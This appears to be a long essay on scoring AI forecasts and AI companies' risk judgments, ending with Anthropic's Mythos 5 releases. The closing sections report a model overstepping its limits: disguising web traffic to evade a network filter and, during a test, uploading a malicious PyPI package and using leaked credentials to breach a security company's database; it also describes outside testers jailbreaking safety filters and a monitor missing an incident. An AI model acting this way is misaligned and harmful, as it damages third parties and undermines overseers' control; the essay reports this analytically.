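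A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that AI risk has no natural baseline "without mitigation", because companies make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. This is a good objection to estimates of what would happen if nobody did anything about AI safety, but a weaker one to a test of a single filter that engineers can switch off.

Still, a test covers only what the testers try. A test of how well Anthropic's filters resisted attack would have missed the gap in them, which was unrelated to their resistance. A company would need a separate prediction about whether its safeguards will be running everywhere they should.

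### When nobody is left to keep score

Extinction also removes the forecaster's incentive to be honest. A proper scoring rule works because the forecaster is scored whether or not the event happens. If the event would kill everyone, the forecaster can be scored only if it doesn't happen. Someone who believes the chance is q and states p then expects a Brier penalty of (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p is zero, whatever q is. The logarithmic score has the same flaw. A forecaster who cared only about the score would therefore always put the chance of extinction at zero.

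The record of extinction forecasts is also biased, because only survivors can read it. If the true risk were 1% a year, humanity would still have a 37% chance of getting through a century, and the survivors would score a forecaster who said 0.1% above one who said 1%. This bias applies only to extinction or something close to it, since plenty of people would survive a chemical attack, a pandemic or a crippled power grid and could check who had predicted it.

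### The dispute over existential risk probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from such difficulties that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They have no objection to the estimates as research, or as a guide for private decisions. Their argument has six main steps:

1. A government that limits people's freedom, for instance by restricting the open release of AI models, must be able to justify its reasons to people who disagree.
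2. It could justify a probability from past cases, from a reliable theory or from a forecaster's judgment.
3. There are no past cases of AI causing extinction, or anything similar enough.
4. There is no theory to calculate from. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics.
5. Forecasters' judgments differ widely (in the tournament, the AI experts' median was about eight times that of the practised forecasters), and no track record can show whose to trust.
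6. The estimates are probably too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it or to forecast it.

They add that even a 1% risk to billions of lives seems to require drastic action, so an unsupported estimate can do great harm.

Their claim about track records rests partly on a thought experiment about two forecasters. Both always know the true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the other is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. But the calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions swamps the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, their luck cancels wherever they agree, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule. If every question concerns an event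 with a true chance below 1%, about a thousand are enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other example, a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million, is even easier to detect. If about 300 such questions passed without a single event, the evidence would favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. They are therefore wrong that exaggerated small risks are "simply empirically undetectable". Their claim that skill at predicting other rare events may not carry over to AI is more convincing, because nobody can check whether it does without examples of AI catastrophes.

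The case that AI risk estimates are inflated is mixed. The selection effects are plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that unsure forecasters give estimates near the top of their range because the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens. But if someone thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, their overall probability is the average, 0.505%, which is about half the higher figure and 50 times the lower one. Reporting that average gives them the best expected score. With extinction, nobody would be left to impose the penalty, so a forecaster who cares only about scores should report a low probability. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set these aside.

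A lack of theory also undermines very low estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, note that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. In their example, a report puts a risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Arguments about AI are surely less reliable than that. If someone calculates a one in a million risk from AI, but there is a one in ten chance that the argument is flawed and a 1% risk if it is, the overall risk is about one in a thousand.

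Decision-makers who decline to use a probability still have to choose what to do. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to support their warnings. It argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to work with rough and contested probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgment themselves when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader replied beneath their essay that they can't be confident of this if forecasts are so unreliable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* is less convincing when it dismisses the worry about tiny probabilities and huge stakes by saying that the claimed probabilities are far from tiny, because the dispute is about whether to believe those probabilities.

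Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. The disagreement is largely about that principle, and no scoring rule can settle it. Someone who accepts the principle will want strong evidence before restricting AI, unlike someone who thinks acting too late is the greater danger. Both can still agree that no track record supports one particular figure, such as 3% rather than 0.3%, and that a policy deserves more confidence if it would be worthwhile at either. The estimates may also have a more modest use. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says he hopes that tracking them will show how people's beliefs about the risks change over time.

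Narayanan and Kapoor do support forecasting AI milestones, such as economic effects or scores on realistic tests, where a good record is evidence of skill. The predictions that companies could most easily score are about such milestones.

### Rewriting "cannot rule out"

When a company says it "cannot rule out" that its model could help someone build a weapon, neither an attack nor the absence of one can prove it wrong, because the phrase fits any probability above zero. That makes it even vaguer than "serious possibility," which Sherman Kent's colleagues read as anything from 20% to 80%.

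A risk judgment that can't be scored can still justify precaution. Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, so it applied the protections it would use if the model could. Anthropic didn't need an exact probability to make that decision, but its statement left nothing to score later.

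Ratings in words have the same fault. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) called the risk from sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". Anthropic later judged the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". A rating in words can also hide how little evidence supports it. The February report called the risk from automated research "very low", but the lowest option in the survey behind that rating was a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 0.1%. METR agreed with the rating only because of other evidence, and recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

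The table turns three of Anthropic's judgments into predictions that someone could score. The probabilities are invented.

| Judgment in the system card | Scorable version |
|---|---|
| It is hard to say whether the model can significantly help people with basic training make known weapons | In a trial that ends by 31 March 2027, science graduates who use the model will score at least 50% higher on a fixed set of planning tasks than those who use only web search: 60% with the safeguards off, 5% with them on |
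| The model cannot replace a world-leading weapons specialist | At least one member of a panel named in advance will give the next top model the highest rating for expertise, 4 out of 4: 10% |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low rather than very low" | An outside evaluator will confirm that a model got out of a test environment in the next quarter: 20% |

Anthropic already collects the ratings in the second row. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, and no expert has yet rated any of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading specialist. If the company predicted a 10% chance that an expert would give a 4, its Brier score would be 0.81 if one did and 0.01 if none did.

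A prediction about a model's test results is useful only if the outcome is uncertain and the test will be run. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two virology tasks for which Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable, so predicting that its successor will pass 0.80 would be too easy. On a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, the model met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, so its successor's result is less certain. But Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that the results reflect real danger. A prediction about a discontinued test could not be scored, so the company would have to promise to run the test once more or name a replacement in advance.

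## How researchers' AI predictions have fared when scored

A forecasting question can become unanswerable if a company drops the measure it depends on. This happened in a survey by The AI Digest, a website about AI trends, which asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. One of the eleven questions was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' ability to persuade people, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025.

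Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Most respondents came from the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Despite these views, respondents didn't overestimate AI progress on most questions.

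### Benchmarks, risk ratings and revenue

| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: faults in real software | 55%, soon revised to 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
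| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, soon revised to 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Epoch AI judged the benchmark forecasts mostly accurate, apart from the one for Cybench, a hacking benchmark. Some respondents had expected companies to withhold high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when it put the best score at 66.3%, but it later corrected that score to 72.6%, which makes the forecast almost 13 points too low. The near-perfect RE-Bench forecast was partly luck, because the result comes from a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks.

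The survey's closest questions to the subject of harm were four about OpenAI's risk ratings, and it had none about whether AI had actually hurt anybody. On three of the four, the median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Three related questions are too few to judge the forecasters by, and the ratings are OpenAI's own opinion of its models.

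Forecasters also badly underestimated revenue. The survey had given them an outdated figure for OpenAI, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed the three companies' combined revenue would double or triple. Starting from the actual figure of about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024, that would have given at most $19 billion, but revenue grew nearly fivefold. The same forecasters expected about three times as much public concern about technology as pollsters found.

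In this survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 made bolder benchmark predictions than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

### The 2022 existential risk tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered a longer period. Its 169 participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both experts and superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress.

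| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Language models' score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

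The four events were not independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models drove them all. If they had been independent, they would favour the experts' probabilities over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. It is safer to treat them as one very unexpected development that surprised the experts less than it did the superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants had been far too optimistic about green technology, so they were not simply cautious about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. These misses offset the experts' advantage on AI, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

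Both groups did much better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: predicting no change, and predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

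The tournament has not yet shown whose views on long-term risk deserve more trust. Short-term accuracy had close to zero correlation with estimates of each long-term risk. People who thought AI might well destroy humanity forecast near-term events about as accurately as people who thought it very unlikely. This evidence is fairly weak, because the participants differed little in accuracy and a score that combines forecasts about hydrogen prices and mathematics tests may be a poor guide to judgment about AI. Still, neither side can cite its forecasting record to support its estimate.

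The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### A virology test and a laboratory trial

The largest error in timing concerned biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., July 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top forecasters on when AI would reach various capabilities that might help someone cause an epidemic. One capability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks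 from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI passed the virology test. AI has now passed it. But nobody can score the epidemic forecast until 2028 is over and, as with any rare catastrophe, one year without such an epidemic would barely favour 0.3% over 1.5%.

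A similar group then made the opposite mistake. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt the laboratory work involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use mid-2025 language models. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

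| Group of novices | Median of all forecasts | Superforecasters | Virologists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 8% | 30% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 16% | 40% | 5.2% |

Those percentages mean that about five novices succeeded without the models and four with them. Such a small trial could easily miss a modest benefit, but if the true success rate with AI had been 27%, about 21 novices would have succeeded instead of four. The virologists knew the work best but made the least accurate predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners.

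So forecasters expected AI to take much longer than it did to pass a written test about laboratory work, but they also expected it to help novices more than it did in a trial in a real laboratory. These results are compatible, but forecasters would appear to have underestimated the danger if judged by the test alone, and to have overestimated it if judged by the trial alone. OpenAI's decision to raise its biological risk rating doesn't settle which is right, because Epoch AI attributes the higher rating to GPT-5.2, which came out after the trial.

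After hearing the trial's results, 65 people answered a second survey. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The respondents also predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues can score those forecasts only if someone funds the repeat trials.

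### METR's trend and its new tasks

The evaluation group METR measures AI models by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour. METR's estimate then was that horizons doubled every seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on its data. At that rate, the horizon 20 months later should have been

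1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, nearly four times the old trend's projection. METR had attached no probability to that trend, so it can't be given a Brier score, but the error was in the same direction as in the tournament.

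The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so they could hardly measure a model that does three or four days' work. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones. The 27-hour figure comes from a newer, harder set with checkable answers.

METR now estimates that the time horizon of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to 47 hours by November 2026. The measured horizon rose from one hour to 27, which implies a doubling every 4.2 months. Progress may have sped up partway through, or the new tasks may give lower readings than the old ones would have. The two readings come from different sets of tasks, so they can't show which explanation is right. Testing the March 2025 models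 on the new tasks would help.

Other uncertainties affect the horizons more than the trend. METR estimates how long a task takes a person from a limited number of attempts, and sometimes has to guess. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a consistent error in those times, as large as the differences between the people tested, could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. However, the starting figure of one hour would move by the same factor, so the growth would still be 27-fold. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and so are recent horizons.

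Fithian's statistical study *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) also found that 30-minute tasks are hardly any harder for AI models than two-minute ones. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens the older part of METR's trend, but it doesn't explain the growth since March 2025, which took place at longer task lengths.

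Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest's survey and now works at METR, made a forecast that is easier to judge. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being under about 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being over about 40. By early March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. Yet the November figure of 27 hours is close to her median. She may have conceded too soon, since the estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Another possibility is that the old tasks, which she had in mind, would have shown a longer horizon than the new ones do.

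She had similar trouble with a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. She first decided that the prediction had failed, but when she reviewed her forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

Even an accurate forecast of METR's measure might be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that the models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR figures from a separate index of model ability, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but that alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. METR also found a gap on tasks that call for judgment.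 When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Forecasters who grade themselves

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over programming and then far surpassing humans in 2027. In the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened and concluded that progress on quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

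The 65% figure depends on how the results are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which mostly kept up with the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category so that computing power would not dominate. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. At 65% of the predicted pace, two years of the scenario would take about three years, and at 84% about two years and five months. They preferred the method that gave the lower score, so they can't have chosen it to make themselves look better.

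Some of the individual grades depend on revisions made after publication. The published graph of time horizons contained an error. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the model that was supposed to produce it. The AI Futures Project disclosed both figures. It also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research in early 2025, partly because METR had since published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The lower estimate put progress in 2025 behind the scenario, and the AI Futures Project thinks the resulting grade is "arguably" too harsh.

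Some individual predictions were too high and others too low. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with the predicted $18 billion. Its authors judged most of the scenario's descriptive passages to be on pace, but these are easier to satisfy than numerical predictions. They concede that one passage, about how companies train their models, was already true when they published it. They also overestimated the leading company's advantage, which they expected to be three to nine months and now put at two months at most.

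An earlier outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was more generous than the forecasters' own. It called the predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated" and put progress only about a month behind. So people who grade themselves are not always more generous than outsiders, at least when they publish how they did the grading.

The State of AI Report, also self-graded, had 33 full hits among its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025. Most of these are now history. The ten from 2025 did worse than usual, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Readers can check the grading against the printed reasons, and in the list published with the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) at least three of the hits look generous:

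- In 2021 the authors predicted that a small model would match the best score on an image-recognition test with a tenth of the parameters. They counted a model with about a fifth of the parameters that scored 89.53%, when the best score was 90.88%.
- In 2023 they predicted that an AI-generated song would enter the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or of Spotify's top hits for 2024. They counted one that they said had "already" done so and another that reached number 27 in Germany.
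- Also in 2023, they predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. The next year's report broadened this to "acquires or builds", and they counted reports of companies building their own chips.

The change of wording is the most serious of these because the State of AI Report says it never edits a forecast after publishing it. Even so, counting all three as misses would only lower the rate of full hits from 48% to 43%.

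The choice of questions affects the record more than these verdicts do. Only four of the 69 forecasts are labeled "safety", and just one of those is about an attack. Some of the nine forecasts now open for 2027 are clear and serious, for example that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a leading lab's closed model. But another consists only of the words "AGI 2027", which nobody could score without first defining AGI.

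| Exercise | Who chose the questions | Who decided the outcomes | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey on 2025 | AI Digest | AI Digest, using published scores and OpenAI's ratings | Revenue and hacking ability too low |
| 2022 tournament | Forecasting Research Institute | Forecasting Research Institute | AI progress too low |
| Virology test | Forecasting Research Institute | The institute, with the biosecurity group SecureBio | Expected years too late |
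| Laboratory trial | Forecasting Research Institute, about Active Site's trial | Active Site | Benefit of AI too high |
| *AI 2027* | Its authors | Its authors | Progress too fast |
| State of AI Report | Its authors | Its authors | Events expected too early |

People who forecast on someone else's questions mostly underestimated AI progress, while people who wrote their own predictions mostly expected things too soon. With six exercises, this could be chance, but it also has a plausible explanation. People who choose their own predictions tend to pick events they find likely or interesting, and leave out developments that never occurred to them. Someone writing questions to cover a subject evenly is more likely to include something that will surprise the forecasters.

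Outsiders who grade someone else's essay also have to choose what to include. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It lists three of the main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The grader also stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to change the grading standards later.

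### What happened after the poor scores

None of the forecasting projects above is known to have stopped because it scored badly. A survey for 2026 opened in January, soon after the 2025 results came in. The Forecasting Research Institute followed its tournament with the biology studies and planned a standing panel of experts on AI. The State of AI Report made nine new forecasts after its worst year since 2018.

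The AI Futures Project also kept publishing, with timeline updates in April and August 2026, according to its own list of posts. Its authors' expected dates had moved later during 2025. By 10 November 2026 they had moved earlier again, and the group titled that month's update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An update replaces a forecast without scoring it, so a group that only updated could be wrong every time and never record a miss. The next test is *AI 2027*'s scenario for 2026, in which the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year.

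These projects had less to fear from a bad score than NASA or the CIA did, because they don't answer to a legislature and candour about mistakes attracts readers. Many of their errors also supported their warnings. If a researcher warns about AI and it then advances faster than they expected, the error makes the warning more urgent. Results that weaken the warning are a better test of whether someone will publish bad news. The AI Futures Project published such a result with its 65% figure, as did the Forecasting Research Institute with its report on the laboratory trial.

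Only projects that published their scores can be examined. This leaves out any researcher who made predictions in 2023, found them embarrassing and never mentioned them again. The State of AI Report says that most forecasts for the year ahead in AI are never checked, and there is little reason to doubt it.

Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, is the hardest case to judge. Its predictions accompany grants but are not publicly used to decide anything. Prieto reported that its staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. It published the average score for the 743 already marked true or false, which was only a little better than guessing. It is unclear whether it has published later totals under its present name, Coefficient Giving, or whether its staff still score their predictions. In March 2022, 1,448 predictions had not yet come due. Only about 13% of all its predictions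 looked four or more years ahead, so more than 1,000 of the 1,448 must have come due by March 2026, which is more than the first analysis covered.

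## What AI companies predict and whether they check

Open Philanthropy's staff gave each prediction a probability and a date. The companies that build the most capable AI models make predictions with more at stake, but they usually state these in words rather than probabilities and set no date for checking them. Anthropic's documents on Claude Mythos 5, a model it released in June 2026, are detailed enough for readers to trace several such judgments from release through the incidents that came to light over the next few months.

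### Frameworks and their moving thresholds

A company's judgments about a model start from its safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards a model needs at a given level of capability. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic publishes a risk report covering all its models every three to six months. With each major release, it also publishes a system card explaining how the new model changes the risk assessment.

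Anthropic keeps revising its thresholds. Its August 2026 risk report lists updated ones for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic had earlier replaced the threshold that triggers its misalignment assessment because the new one better matched the danger, and it believed that several past models would meet the new one. That is a sensible reason, but changing thresholds makes predictions hard to compare, because "does not cross the threshold" can refer to a different threshold in each document. Judging each model against both the old and the new threshold for one round would solve this.

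According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A company that must stop when a model crosses a threshold has a strong commercial reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. A weaker pledge reduces that temptation, but it also leaves outsiders with less to check, since the company may continue whatever it finds.

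The index, from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, is the broadest comparison of the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for how they assess risk. For its safety framework, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The nonprofit found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide, and it recommended measurable thresholds for all three companies. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind, apart from its executives, could halt a release.

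None of the index's 37 indicators measures whether a company's predictions came true, so a good grade reflects disclosure and procedure more than accuracy. Seven reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far they disagreed. Small differences can also change a grade. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, when 2.30 would apparently have kept it at C+. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, six days before Anthropic released Mythos 5.

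Google DeepMind came closer to forecasting in a 2024 study of dangerous capabilities, for which it commissioned outside forecasts to go with its own tests. Anyone can score a forecast tied to a test, as long as somebody keeps running the test on newer models with the original pass mark. OpenAI showed how easily a company can prevent such scoring when it removed persuasion from its tracked risks, which spoiled a question in the AI Digest's survey.

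### Five judgments at the release of Mythos 5

Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5, for the general public, has extra filters that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has some of those filters lifted and went only to vetted partners. The system card that Anthropic published on 9 June contains many judgments about the pair, including these five:

| Judgment in June 2026 | What came later |
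|---|---|
| The risk of significant harm from misaligned actions is "very low" | Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August |
| Safeguards keep the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "low but still not negligible" | Anthropic revised its rating for this category after disclosing a gap in its filters |
| The model is not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers | Anthropic reached the same verdict on the next model, Mythos 5.1 |
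| Fable 5's cybersecurity filters will hold for "several days" of continuous expert attack | Outside testers had partly broken them by the time of release |
| Operators at other companies would be "fairly likely" to notice steps towards major harm | In a test on past incidents, a monitor that read the model's reasoning missed the worst one |

None of the five judgments includes a probability or a date for checking it. The one about cybersecurity filters is the closest to scorable because it mentions a length of time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, attacked the filters as the release approached. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak, a way past the filters, that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of an attack from the model, but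 they couldn't reliably get a whole attack.

The filters lasted a few hours if any jailbreak counts as a failure, but they survived the time tested if only a complete attack counts. AISI also cautioned that its results were interim and that the hours spent didn't measure how robust the filters were compared with others. A scorable prediction might have given a 60% chance that no outside team would complete a fixed set of tasks within 72 hours. Its Brier score, where lower is better, would then be 0.16 if no team succeeded and 0.36 if one did. Anthropic would also have needed to publish the prediction before the testing. It stated its expectation in the same document as AISI's results, so readers can't tell which came first.

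Anthropic came closer to testing a prediction about the pace of its own progress. Mythos Preview, its most capable model until then, had jumped above the long-run trend on an internal index of ability. Anthropic reasoned that if this jump had begun a runaway acceleration, Mythos 5 should have been even further above the trend. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and Mythos Preview 158.9, which put Mythos 5 about as far above the trend as Mythos Preview had been. The reasoning is good because the result could have shown an acceleration. But the 95% ranges around the two scores overlap heavily, so the comparison could have missed a modest one.

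The tests themselves are becoming less useful. Anthropic had used a set of automated research tasks to rule out dangerous ability, but Mythos 5 passed the thresholds set by top human performance on all but one of them. The exception was writing a compiler, where it scored 85.3% against a threshold of 90%. Anthropic therefore stopped relying on these tasks and gave more weight to its staff's experience of working with the model, which is much harder to score.

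Yet Anthropic can keep a careful record of measurements. It found that one test, in which a model tries to make a small language model train faster, had run on different processors. It reran the test and printed the old and new figures for eight earlier models side by side. The speed-up for Mythos Preview rose from 42 times to 61. A company could likewise list its old risk judgments next to what happened.

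### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated the risk from misaligned models at least five times since October 2025. The first rating, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was practice for later obligations.

| Date | Models covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use that summer | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
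| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | All current models | Low |

The series is useful because it shows that the company has become more pessimistic, but readers can't tell by how much. The wording is inconsistent even within one document. The executive summary of the June system card gave the risk as "low", while two passages later in the card gave it as "very low". Someone who had read only the summary would have seen no change in August.

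The argument behind the August rating has a similar gap. Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models have some severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It gave four lines of support. Two of them make such misalignment "unlikely", and the other two make it "somewhat unlikely". Take "unlikely" to mean that a line of evidence would, by itself, bring an even chance down to 20%, and "somewhat unlikely" to mean 30%. If the four lines are independent, their odds multiply:

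(1/4)² × (3/7)² ≈ 0.0115, or a probability of about 1.1%

If all four rest on the same evidence, the probability stays near 20%. Anthropic also thought that safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in such a case. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, and a catastrophe would otherwise follow, the remaining risk is between about 0.5% and 8%. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the wording, and a government would probably treat 0.5% and 8% very differently.

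In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the August change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of the cybersecurity incidents. A rating without a number allows a company to say it has become less certain without deciding whether it was wrong. Another revision came closer to marking a prediction as wrong. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company retroactively changed its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after it disclosed the eleven-month gap in its filters.

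### What Mythos 5 did

Anthropic had seen mild versions of the problem before release. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5, it found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses. In one case the model disguised its web traffic to get past a network filter, and its reasoning included a remark that this might count as evading security controls. Anthropic reported these cases in the system card and concluded that Mythos 5 did not raise the overall risk significantly above the level it had described for Mythos Preview.

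On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests a model has to retrieve hidden data from a target machine. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

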